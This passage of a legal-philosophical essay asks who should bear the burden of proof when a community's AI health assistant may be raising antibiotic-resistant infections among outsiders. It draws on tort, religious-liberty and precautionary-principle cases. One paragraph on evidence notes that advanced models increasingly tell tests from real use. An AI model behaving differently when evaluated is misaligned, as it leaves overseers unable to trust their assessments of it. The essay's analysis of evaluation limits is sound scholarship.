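It may also understate causation. Suppose a patient catches a resistant infection from a member in March, but would otherwise have caught one at a hospital in November. The assistant contributed to her illness in March, but her case adds nothing to the yearly excess. According to the manual's epidemiology chapter, doubling of risk is unreliable where an exposure speeds up a disease. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, because epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure. That would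 help in a large study, but splitting 96 cases by month would leave about eight per month.

A regulator can act without identifying a particular victim. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability of a causal relationship is very low, whereas a tort court requires a probability above 50%. Whether a claim of diffuse harm goes to a regulator or a court may therefore matter as much as who carries the burden of proof.

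### Where courts have relaxed the rule

Courts have sometimes found the ordinary rule too harsh. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a hormone drug her mother took during pregnancy. Many companies had sold it, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had bought. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company had to prove that it could not have made the pills or else pay a share of the damages equal to its market share.

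In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. Britain's House of Lords held that a worker needed to show only that an employer had materially increased his risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma.

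*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) involved an increase in risk closer to the outsiders' numbers. Factory dust had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma by about 18% above the background level, and her employer argued that it should pay only if it had at least doubled her risk. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, and her family won. By that standard, a 20% increase could be enough.

Some courts treat a reduced chance of recovery as an injury in itself, under a doctrine called loss of chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The Washington Supreme Court allowed the claim even though he would probably have died anyway. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

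None of these decisions fits the antibiotics case exactly. Sindell knew that she was a victim of DES but not which company had injured her, whereas the outsiders can identify the community but not its victims. Richard Delgado proposed in 1982 that courts extend *Sindell* to such claimants by shifting the burden to defendants and having them pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that they caused the injury. If each infection cost a patient $60,000, the community would pay $10,000 to each of the 96 patients, a total of $960,000, the cost of 16 infections. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* reports that courts had not adopted such proposals, although they let litigants rely more and more on epidemiology.

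The English asbestos rule has limits. The House of Lords refused to relax the requirement to prove causation in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a premature baby's blindness had several quite different possible causes. The outsiders could reply that careless doctors and the assistant act through the same mechanism, the overuse of antibiotics. Loss of chance looks less promising for them, because courts mostly apply it to doctors, who owe a duty to the patient, and the community never took the outsiders into its care.

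The outsiders still have to show that the assistant raises infections, and a single year of hospital counts may not be enough. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology focuses on *general causation*, which is whether an agent can cause a disease at all. The exceptions help a claimant who has shown general causation but cannot prove which victim the agent harmed or which wrongdoer was responsible. In *Fairchild*, for example, nobody doubted that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

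### Who holds the evidence

Other evidence might be better than the hospital count, but the community holds most of it. It has the assistant's weights (the numbers that define how the model behaves) and may have logs of members' questions and the assistant's advice.

Outsiders could pose as members and question the assistant themselves, but its answers may vary with the wording of a question and from one attempt to the next. Suppose it gives reckless advice in one conversation out of a hundred. A tester who holds a hundred conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls testing outputs alone insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment and warns that small differences in prompting can change results. The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse,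 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Logs would avoid much of this, since they record the advice members received. They would not show whether a member took the tablets, and they would contain intimate medical details members never agreed to share with their neighbours. They may also be the only record, because if the community runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, the company that built the model cannot see how the community uses it. If the community had kept no logs, or had changed the assistant's settings after the complaint, nobody could reconstruct last year's advice. A court can order a party to hand over documents, and EU law now has disclosure rules for defective products, but both depend on the records having been kept.

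Access to a system's records may not be enough either. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, mostly at the European Commission's research centre) works through three cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. It assumes that the defendant cooperates and supplies documentation, training data and logs. Even then, it finds, an expert would struggle to prove fault, a defect or causation, because these systems learn correlations rather than causes, are hard to interpret, behave unpredictably and may go on learning after release. It concludes that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof.

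Their conclusion applies only partly here. They chose systems that can cause physical damage directly, where an expert may need to explain why a machine made one movement. The outsiders need to know how often the assistant recommends antibiotics and what members did next, not why it recommends them. Well-kept logs could show how often it does so. Disclosure would probably help the outsiders more than it would help the victim of a faulty drone, though it would not show how many infections followed.

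### Harm compared with what?

The harm the assistant adds is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Before it existed, some members presumably bought antibiotics online or followed a relative's advice. If the community lost it, they might ask an ordinary chatbot.

AI researchers call this difference *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone alleging a risk to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the open model adds, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete and therefore insufficient to show an increased risk, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. Their framework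 covers deliberate misuse, whereas the community means to cure people, but showing harm requires a comparison in both cases.

The comparison can considerably weaken the outsiders' case. Suppose that, without the assistant, members would have used other tools that would have caused 10 of the 16 extra infections anyway. The assistant then accounts for only six. To detect a rise from 90 to 96 infections a year, the outsiders would need to see at least 107 in one year, which would happen about one year in seven.

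Later work has made the method more precise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk if attackers gained nothing from AI, then calculates how much AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same separation for setting limits that would apply to every company. But Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models.

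Developers also use different baselines: some compare a new model with a world without modern AI, others with the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that company policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A community could defend its AI in the same way by pointing to a chatbot that recommends antibiotics just as freely.

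But each new system then becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. Suppose five communities launch assistants one after another, and each raises infections by 10% over the level it found. Yearly infections rise from 80 to about 129, but each step is small enough that a one-year test would usually miss it. It seems sensible to use two baselines. The right one for deciding how much a single community is responsible for is what its members would otherwise have done. A regulator watching the total needs a fixed baseline from before any of the assistants existed.

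Some of this evidence could be available long before the infections occur. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers how to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when the true outcomes are delayed or unknowable. In the antibiotics case, an expert could put a thousand of the members' past questions to the assistant, an ordinary chatbot and a panel of local doctors, and count how often each recommends antibiotics. If the assistant did so 400 times and the chatbot 250, chance could not reasonably explain the difference. The two sides would still have to argue about how many of those recommendations lead to infections among the outsiders.

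## Why might the outsiders have to prove the harm?

The outsiders made the complaint, so most people would expect them to prove it. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) cites experiments in which people tended to think that whoever starts an argument has the burden of proof. When the harm is diffuse, that expectation can settle the dispute by itself, because the side with the burden often cannot meet it. Lawyers and philosophers have defended the expectation in several ways, and their defences support rather different rules.

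### Whoever asserts must prove

Under an old legal maxim, the person who asserts something has to prove it, not the person who denies it. The outsiders assert that the assistant makes people ill, and the community only denies it. If that describes the dispute correctly, the outsiders must prove their claim, and they lose if they can't.

But that description depends on wording, because the community also makes assertions, for instance that its assistant is safe and that careless doctors caused the extra infections. Dare and Kingsbury argue that when people want to find out the truth, everyone has to give reasons for what they claim, and neither view should win by default. In one of their examples, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was linked to stomach ulcers, which doctors then blamed on stomach acid. Their 1988 trial clearly showed the bacterium's role,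 but the U.S. National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the medical profession was wrong to treat the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could displace, though they acknowledge that the older treatments were safe and worked fairly well.

Dare and Kingsbury accept an uneven burden where people care more about avoiding one kind of mistake than about the truth. Suppose a homeowner hires a handyman to clean his gutters and offers him a ladder. The homeowner has to show that the ladder is safe. He would also have to under the maxim that whoever makes a claim must prove it, but Dare and Kingsbury think he has to because the handyman could fall. The outsiders could argue for precaution on the same grounds, since they are the ones who could be hurt.

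The community can reply that a regulator has to make a decision. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that the law aims at practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief. The regulator has to restrict the assistant or leave it alone, so she needs a default for when the evidence is evenly balanced. This argument doesn't establish which default she should use.

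A better version of the maxim puts the burden on whoever asks for official action, as the statute in *Greenwich Collieries* did. Rewording the claim doesn't shift the burden under this version, because only the outsiders want the regulator to act. But the maxim still doesn't explain why people who ask for force should have to prove more than people who ask to be left alone.

Requiring the outsiders to prove the harm still leaves the community with some duties. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes the burden of having enough evidence for a claim from the burden of presenting arguments for it, and holds that different rules determine who bears each. So the outsiders might have to argue first even if the community should have had some evidence of safety before it launched the assistant.

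### Proving that something is harmless

*Liberty, Presumption of*, an encyclopedia entry on a libertarian website, argues on logical grounds that the burden of proof must fall on whoever challenges an act as harmful. Someone who wants to show that an act is harmless must defeat every possible objection to it. There is no limit to the possible objections, so she could never finish. A challenger needs to establish only one specific objection. It would be nonsensical to give the burden to the side that cannot meet it.

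This is a good argument against making the community prove that its assistant does no harm of any kind. It is much weaker once the outsiders have named a harm. They say that the assistant raises drug-resistant infections by 20%, and both sides can test that claim against the hospital count. With one year's count, detecting a real 10% rise is about as hard for the outsiders as ruling one out is for the community, so neither side has a logical advantage.

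The community might answer that the outsiders can always allege another harm. Suppose it must disprove twenty harms, from allergic reactions to liver damage, and a harmless assistant has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it has only about a 12% chance of passing all twenty. But moving the burden to the outsiders does not solve the problem. If they run twenty independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless assistant has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. In both cases the remedy is to make the outsiders say in advance which harm they allege, how the assistant causes it and roughly how large it is. This requirement resembles a burden of production more than a burden of persuasion.

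There is also a risk that the community will cite the outsiders' failure to prove their case as proof that the assistant is safe. The legal scholar Richard Gaskins, whom *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) discusses, found that "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" is a common pattern in public argument.

### A presumption in favour of liberty

A central idea of liberal political thought may supply the missing reason for putting the burden of proof on whoever asks for force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996), liberals typically hold that people are free to act as they like until somebody justifies a restriction. John Stuart Mill wrote that "the burden of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty", and Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls took similar positions.

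Benn illustrated the idea with a man splitting pebbles on a beach. He doesn't owe a justification to a passer-by who finds this pointless, but she owes him one if she handcuffs him to make him stop. Gerald Gaus, who made the presumption a foundation of his political philosophy, used this example repeatedly. Applied to the antibiotics dispute, the argument is that using force against people requires a justification, the only one offered is harm to the outsiders, and an unproved harm justifies nothing, so whoever wants the assistant restricted must prove the harm.

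Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that Benn's example shows at best something trivial. A story that contains only one moral concern will create a presumption in favour of that concern, and in Benn's story nobody's health, for instance, depends on the pebbles. Gaus and Shaun Nichols also tried to show experimentally that most people share the intuition, but Brennan and Freiman do not think the results show this.

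An equally simple story could support the other side. A man on a beach is about to prick a sleeping stranger with a needle that is probably clean, and most people would expect him to explain himself first. A contributor to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2018) asks why liberty should be the default rather than peace, stability or justice. Thomas Hobbes, for example, thought peace mattered most. The outsiders could even appeal to liberty themselves. On the republican conception of freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Philip Pettit among others, a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if the holder never uses it. The outsiders could say they are unfree in this sense because their health depends partly on settings that the community can change at any time without asking them.

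*Liberty, Presumption of* rests the presumption entirely on the logical argument about numberless objections, to avoid this quarrel over values. But that argument is weak here, because the outsiders have named one objection and are willing to test it. Some critics complain that the presumption protects trivial freedoms as much as vital ones. *Liberty, Presumption of* compares this to condemning an umbrella because it keeps the rain off ordinary people as well as great ones. The reply is fair if the protection harms no one. Here it may lead to 16 infections a year, so a regulator has good reason to ask how much the freedom matters to those who have it.

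Douglas Husak criticised the presumption in *The Presumption of Freedom* (1983). But his later book on criminal law, *Overcriminalization*, included a "burden of proof constraint" on new crimes. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts three of the four constraints that Husak finds within criminal law, but rejects this one. Someone can consistently doubt a general presumption of freedom and still want one where the state threatens punishment. An order to change a health assistant's settings is a milder restriction, at least until somebody disobeys it.

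Critics of a social practice rarely share the values behind it. In *Burden of Proof Rules in Social Criticism*, Räikkä (1997) argues that people who defend discrimination by nationality or species assume dubious burden-of-proof rules, because no shared values establish which presumption is reasonable. In *Global justice and the logic of the burden of proof*, Räikkä (2005) finds the same kind of fault with those who deny that rich countries have duties to poor people abroad. A community that believes in self-treatment and neighbours who fear infection may disagree in the same way. If they do, demanding proof takes one side's values for granted, even though it sounds neutral.

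Even if force always needs a justification, the argument also doesn't show that the justification must be a *proved* harm. A 40% chance that 16 people a year will catch a resistant infection is a reason to act, although it falls short of a preponderance of the evidence. Feinberg accepted the presumption but let a grave harm count at a low probability. The presumption therefore gives the regulator a reason to leave the assistant alone when she has no evidence of harm, and it obliges the outsiders to bring her some. It takes a further argument to show that she must wait until they have convinced her.

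### Fear of unfamiliar groups

The remaining argument is that the people who decide may be biased against the community. Regulators and judges mostly come from the majority, and people tend to find an unfamiliar group's practices more dangerous than their own. If the community had to prove to these officials that its AI was harmless, it would lose some cases that it would win before a fairer judge. Making the outsiders prove the harm is supposed to correct for this.

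The bias has occurred in at least some cases. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), Hialeah, Florida, had passed rules against animal sacrifice after a Santería church announced plans to open there. The city said carcasses were a danger to public health. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rules because the city tolerated similar dangers from other sources, such as hunters who disposed of their kills and restaurants that threw out meat.

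However, moving the burden of proof to the outsiders is a poor correction for such bias. Suppose a fair regulator would put the probability of harm at 40%, but a regulator who dislikes the community puts it at 60%. The biased regulator would restrict the assistant even if the outsiders had to prove harm by a preponderance of the evidence. The community would be protected only if they had to meet the clear and convincing standard. The argument about prejudice therefore mainly supports a higher standard of proof, or a requirement that the regulator compare the community's AI with ordinary products that carry the same risk. The Court used such a comparison in *Hialeah*.

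Bias can also favor the community. Some minorities are popular, and a community with 40,000 members, its own AI and good lawyers may have more influence than sick people who don't know one another.

### From a person to a group and its tool

All of these arguments are easiest to accept for one person acting alone. Two well-known theories of group autonomy extend such protection to communities. Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), argues that people need a secure culture to choose how to live. He supports "external protections", which shield a minority from decisions by the larger society, but generally not "internal restrictions", which limit members' basic liberties. He thinks even external protections are justified only if they make groups more equal rather than letting one oppress another. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), argues that groups have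 no special rights and that their authority comes from members' freedom to associate and live by conscience. In his view, a group may run its affairs in illiberal ways as long as members can leave.

Neither theory gives the community much support in this dispute. Kymlicka's protections lose their justification when they place serious burdens on another group that is no better off. Kukathas relies on the freedom to leave, and the outsiders cannot leave an association they never joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly presents the liberal debate about groups as being about interference with a group's *internal* self-government. It grants that groups may have the freedom to make mistakes, but in this case the mistake would mostly harm the outsiders.

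A whole community can also affect outsiders more than one member can. It is reasonable to presume that any one member may do as he likes, because his own effect on outsiders is tiny, but that presumption does not obviously cover a single setting that governs the AI's advice to all 40,000 members.

The assistant is a tool with no liberty of its own that anyone has to respect here, but restricting a tool can severely restrict the people who use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Friedrich Hayek's remark that there can be no freedom of the press if the government controls the instruments of printing. Restricting the assistant would still leave members free to believe in self-treatment, teach it and practise it within the law, which makes the restriction look lighter than a ban on the conduct. The weight of the presumption should probably depend on how much members rely on the assistant and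 on what the regulator wants to change. Members would lose more if the regulator shut the assistant down than if it required the assistant to suggest a laboratory test before antibiotics.

### When the state had to prove the danger

Religious-liberty law has dealt with similar questions, and in its most protective cases the government carries the burden of proof. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Wisconsin had fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade. The state predicted that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared for the outside world and become a burden on society. The U.S. Supreme Court called this prediction highly speculative. The state had no specific evidence that many people left or that those who did needed public support, and the Amish had a long record of looking after themselves.

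The Amish first had to prove that their objection was sincere and religious and that high school would endanger their way of life. Experts on Amish life and education testified for them, and the Court doubted that many other groups could prove as much. It also said that a philosophical rejection of modern values, like Henry David Thoreau's, would not have been enough. A patients' association or a region with its own AI would therefore get no help from *Yoder*, and a community that believes in self-treatment would get help only if the belief were religious. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had emphasized how law-abiding the Amish were, which he thought irrelevant. His objection suggests that an equally sincere group with a worse reputation might have lost.

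*Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) is closer to the antibiotics dispute because it involved a substance, a health risk and evenly balanced evidence. About 130 American members of a church that began in Brazil drank a sacramental tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen banned by federal law. The government said the tea could cause psychotic reactions, irregular heartbeats and bad interactions with other drugs. It also feared that some tea would reach people outside the church, and pointed to rising use of hallucinogens in general. The church produced studies suggesting that its ritual use was safe. It also said that it imported little tea, that there was hardly any market for it and that none had reached outsiders before. The trial judge found the evidence on health evenly balanced and the evidence on whether tea would reach outsiders "virtually balanced".

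The government therefore lost. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 gives the federal government the burdens of both production and persuasion when it substantially burdens someone's religious practice. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this applied even at the early stage when the church was asking for a temporary order. The government also argued that a drug law cannot work if judges make exceptions to it. The Court answered that the law already had an exception for peyote, which many thousands of Native Americans use in worship, and that the government had to show the danger from this particular church's use.

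A regulator bound by the same rule would have to leave the assistant alone if the two epidemiologists' evidence were evenly balanced. But the Act is a choice by Congress, much like the miners' statute, and it does not bind the states. *O Centro* shows that a burden on the accuser can work in practice and can protect a tool that is central to a group's practice. It provides little independent support for the view that the accuser *ought* to bear it.

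### When the danger was contagion

Courts have been far less protective when a group's conduct could spread disease. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), Henning Jacobson refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the state fined him five dollars. He offered to prove that vaccination was often useless or dangerous, but the trial court would not hear the evidence. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two. It ruled that the legislature, not a court or jury, should choose between competing medical theories. Massachusetts didn't have to prove that Jacobson was likely to infect anyone.

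The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law required childhood vaccination against nine diseases. The authorities fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for refusing it for his two children, and nurseries turned away other families' children. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state has to show that an interference with private life is necessary. The court nevertheless gave the Czech authorities wide discretion, relied on broad medical agreement in favour of vaccination and ruled for them by sixteen votes to one. It accepted that about 100,000 children were vaccinated each year and that five or six suffered serious and possibly lasting damage. That rate is close to the extra 4 in 100,000 that the outsiders complain of, though the vaccinated children also gained protection. The dissenting judge, Krzysztof Wojtyczek,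 wanted a separate justification for each disease.

The American dispute over Amish schools is still going on. In 2019, after the worst measles outbreak in the United States for over 25 years, New York ended the religious exemption from its school vaccination law. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and several Amish men sued. A trial judge dismissed their case, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, upheld the dismissal. Education Week (2025) reported that one of the court's reasons was that the law did not amount to the "existential threat" the Amish had faced in *Yoder*. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case from earlier that year about parents who objected to storybooks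 in class.

On 30 June 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled against the Amish in *Miller v. McDonald*. *Mahmoud* requires strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, when a law burdens parents in the same *way* as the law in *Yoder*, by interfering with a child's religious development. The judges held that vaccination does not do this, however serious the burden. Siri, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, writes in *Round Two for Religious Freedom* (2026) that they have asked the Supreme Court a second time to take the case. The justices have yet to decide whether to hear it, according to WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*. The same report describes measles spreading in Amish communities and elsewhere, and New York's governor has declared an emergency.

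Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a state doesn't have to prove that a particular group is dangerous if its law is neutral towards religion and applies generally. The law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The Amish conceded that vaccination reduces disease, so they had to argue that the law wasn't neutral or general. They pointed out that New York still exempted children for medical reasons, and argued that their own tiny, isolated population posed far less risk than all those children combined.

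The judges rejected that comparison and looked at the risk from religious exemptions as a whole and at how the unvaccinated children were distributed. Health officials want at least 95% of pupils vaccinated, but nearly all the pupils in the Amish schools were unvaccinated. Legislators had heard that New York City traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. The state did not have to show that anyone had caught measles from the three schools.

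The outsiders could use this reasoning if a legislature forbade every health assistant to recommend antibiotics without a doctor's approval. The outsiders would not have to show that this community's assistant had caused 16 infections. The community could not excuse itself by pointing to its small size, especially since its assistant concentrates antibiotic use in one place. But the law would have to be general. If it left ordinary chatbots free to recommend the same drugs just as often, a religious community could argue that the state treated comparable secular conduct better. Strict scrutiny would then apply, and the state would have to justify the restriction in detail.

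The vaccination cases are also easier because nobody seriously disputed how measles or smallpox spreads, and officials could check records to see who was unvaccinated. In the antibiotics dispute, the general mechanism of resistance is equally familiar, but the parties disagree about whether the assistant increases antibiotic use. In *Yoder* the state had neither an explanation of how the harm would occur nor a record of it occurring. Courts seem to ask for less evidence about the particular group when the danger is well understood and falls on other people.

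### Who is making the claim?

In all five of these cases, a government wanted to restrict someone. It has to prove its case partly because it is powerful. New York could audit the schools, trace infections and fine offenders. The federal government could bring its own scientists to *O Centro*, though the evidence on health still came out evenly balanced. Most outsiders lack comparable powers and resources. A patient who sues the community cannot inspect its logs without a court's help, and she may not be able to afford an epidemiologist.

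One reason for putting the burden on the claimant still applies when private people sue. If they win, the state forces members to give up their assistant, just as it would if a public authority had sued. The reason based on unequal resources does not apply in the same way, and against a well-funded community it may favour the outsiders. *Yoder* and *O Centro* are therefore better guides when a health authority brings the case than when a few neighbours do.

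## Why might the community have to prove its AI safe?

Neighbours who cannot inspect the assistant's logs or pay for an epidemiologist have good reason to want the community to prove its AI safe. They can draw an argument from environmental law, where harms are often hard to trace. West Germany wrote a *precautionary principle* into its environmental law in the 1970s, and many treaties and statutes have since adopted one. Roughly, the principle is that authorities should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. But people use the name for at least three different rules, and only one of them shifts the burden of proof.

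### Three rules with one name

The mildest rule is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator bound by this rule could not make the outsiders wait until the science was settled. She could still decide not to act against the assistant because she found their evidence weak or the remedy too expensive.

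Under a stronger rule, an uncertain threat is a reason to restrict an activity. The strongest rule, *precautionary burden-shifting*, requires whoever creates a possible danger to prove that it is safe. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists endorsed both rules at a meeting convened by an American group, the Science and Environmental Health Network. Their statement, printed in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Under the statement, the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should also bear the burden of proof. Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* lists the two rules as separate tenets.

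Howard is right to separate the rule that uncertainty justifies restriction from the rule that shifts the burden of proof. The first lowers the standard of proof, but the outsiders must still show a threat, perhaps only one that is 20% likely. The second makes the community prove its AI harmless but doesn't set how strong that proof must be, so it can be the milder rule even though it sounds tougher. A regulator who sees a 30% chance of harm will restrict the assistant under the first rule if the threshold is 20%. She will leave it alone under the second if the community only has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that it is harmless.

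*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI because many experts think it might cause human extinction. It holds that the precautionary principle requires states to act, rather than merely justifying action. Even if that is right, a government's duty to regulate does not settle who must prove what at a hearing about one health assistant.

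### The test in *Telstra v Hornsby*

An Australian court explained in detail how the burden of proof can shift in a dispute over a mobile phone base station, *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). Telstra, a phone company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor reception. Residents feared the radiation would harm their health. The council refused permission, although its own officers had recommended approval (Bateman and Cashmere 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*). Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, where the Chief Judge, Brian Preston, decided the application afresh.

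Preston held that the burden shifts only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that threat. In this case, environmental damage included damage to public health. To decide whether the uncertainty was scientific, Preston borrowed a test of "reasonable scientific plausibility" from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. A theoretical risk can pass this test if it comes from a rigorous hypothesis supported by at least a minority of the scientific community, but not if it rests on speculation or intuition.

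Once both conditions hold, the decision-maker assumes that the threat is real, and the proponent has to show that it is absent or negligible. If the proponent fails, the authority may take precautions, but they must be proportionate to the threat.

Telstra won because the first condition was not met. The expected emissions were well within the safety standard, and the court accepted expert evidence that they "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council had relied mainly on objectors who were not experts. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the court found their fears unsubstantiated and granted conditional consent. The burden of proof therefore never shifted, and Preston could have decided the case without explaining when it does. Courts in the neighbouring state of Victoria have since applied his two conditions.

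When residents in Pakistan had a similar fear about electromagnetic fields from an electricity grid station, the Supreme Court took a different approach. Before deciding how to deal with the lack of evidence, it appointed an expert to study the plans and report on any danger to health.

### Limits on the shift

In *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, a talk to Queensland officials about firefighting foam, Preston (2017) answered critics of shifting the burden of proof and set out the shift's limits. The proponent does not have to prove that there is no risk at all, and the burden shifts only on the question of whether damage will occur. If the proponent fails to prove that it won't, the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage against social and economic factors and may still approve the project.

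Precautions also have drawbacks, including lost livelihoods, and the authority has to take them into account. It should treat comparable cases alike and review its measures as new evidence arrives. It can often let an activity continue in steps. In one case the court allowed a limestone quarry that might harm tiny animals living in the rock, on condition that the operator monitored the effects and changed its methods if necessary. Preston insists that this differs from trial and error because the authority sets the goal in advance and the monitoring has to be good enough to give statistical confidence in the result.

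Courts do sometimes refuse permission outright. In *Leatch v National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993), the same court refused to grant a licence needed for a road project, because scientists knew too little about the road's effect on the Giant Burrowing Frog. But it added that better information might justify a licence later.

It is unclear which burden shifts. The *Telstra* judgment calls it an "evidentiary" burden, which suggests the burden of production. But it also refers to a proponent who fails "to prove that there is no threat", which sounds like the burden of persuasion. The passages that Preston quotes do not name a standard of proof. A legislature that borrowed this test for AI would have to specify both the burden and the standard. Otherwise, a community that had produced good but not convincing evidence of safety would not know whether it had won.

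### The test applied to the antibiotics example

The outsiders' first claim is that the assistant raises infections from 80 to 96 a year. Preston judges seriousness by factors such as the scale of the threat, how long the damage lasts and how easy it is to manage or reverse. Sixteen extra infections a year in one district is fairly few, and the community could change the assistant's settings tomorrow, but resistant infections can kill. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, though she would probably call the threat serious. Plausibility is easier to establish, since doctors understand how heavy antibiotic use breeds resistance and the hospital counts fit the claim.

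The burden then shifts to the community, which has to overcome the random variation in the counts. If "negligible" means an increase below 5%, the community could prove its case in a single year, at the usual 5% significance level, only with 68 infections or fewer. Even a completely harmless assistant would pass in only about one year in ten. This would be very unfair if failure meant a ban. It is more tolerable if the regulator only assumes 16 infections and looks for a proportionate response, such as making the assistant recommend a laboratory test before antibiotics.

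Cumulative harm fits the test less well. Preston counts the combined effect of many actions as a threat, so the regulator may consider all the resistant infections that doctors, other communities and the assistant help cause. But nobody seriously doubts that overuse of antibiotics causes resistance, and Preston says that where damage is fairly certain, an authority should take ordinary preventive measures and does not need the precautionary principle. The uncertainty is about how much this assistant adds to the resistance.

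The word "negligible" also causes a problem here. If the community must show that the combined threat is negligible, it will fail whatever it does, because careless doctors will keep prescribing. If it must show only that its own share is negligible, outsiders may go unprotected. Twenty communities that each added 1.6 infections a year could all pass, although together they would add 32. An overall limit, divided among the contributors as Feinberg proposed for pollution, would handle this better than shifting the burden of proof.

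The test seems designed for the claim about the last-resort drug. Losing the drug could affect a whole country and might be permanent. The loss is also plausible, since bacteria have already become resistant to colistin, a drug that doctors keep in reserve. The outsiders would still need some evidence about this community, such as early signs of resistance in samples from its members. If they had that evidence, the community could not show within a few years that the threat was negligible, so the regulator would have to assume that the drug will fail.

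That assumption can greatly exaggerate the danger. In the five-step chain described earlier, the feared injury had about a 33% chance of happening. Suppose losing the drug would kill 60 outsiders over ten years. A regulator who weighs the loss by its probability counts about 20 deaths, but one who assumes it will happen counts all 60. Jacqueline Peel, a legal scholar whose criticisms Preston discusses, calls the assumption "overly stark" and wants authorities to weigh the consequences of each option by their risk instead. Preston replies that if authorities do not assume the damage, they have no reason to take it seriously. Peel has the better argument, because 20 expected deaths are a good reason to act.

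### Creating the danger

The simplest argument for shifting the burden is that the community, not the outsiders, chose to run the assistant. As in Dare and Kingsbury's ladder example, people who expose others to a possible danger for their own purposes should show that what they are doing is safe.

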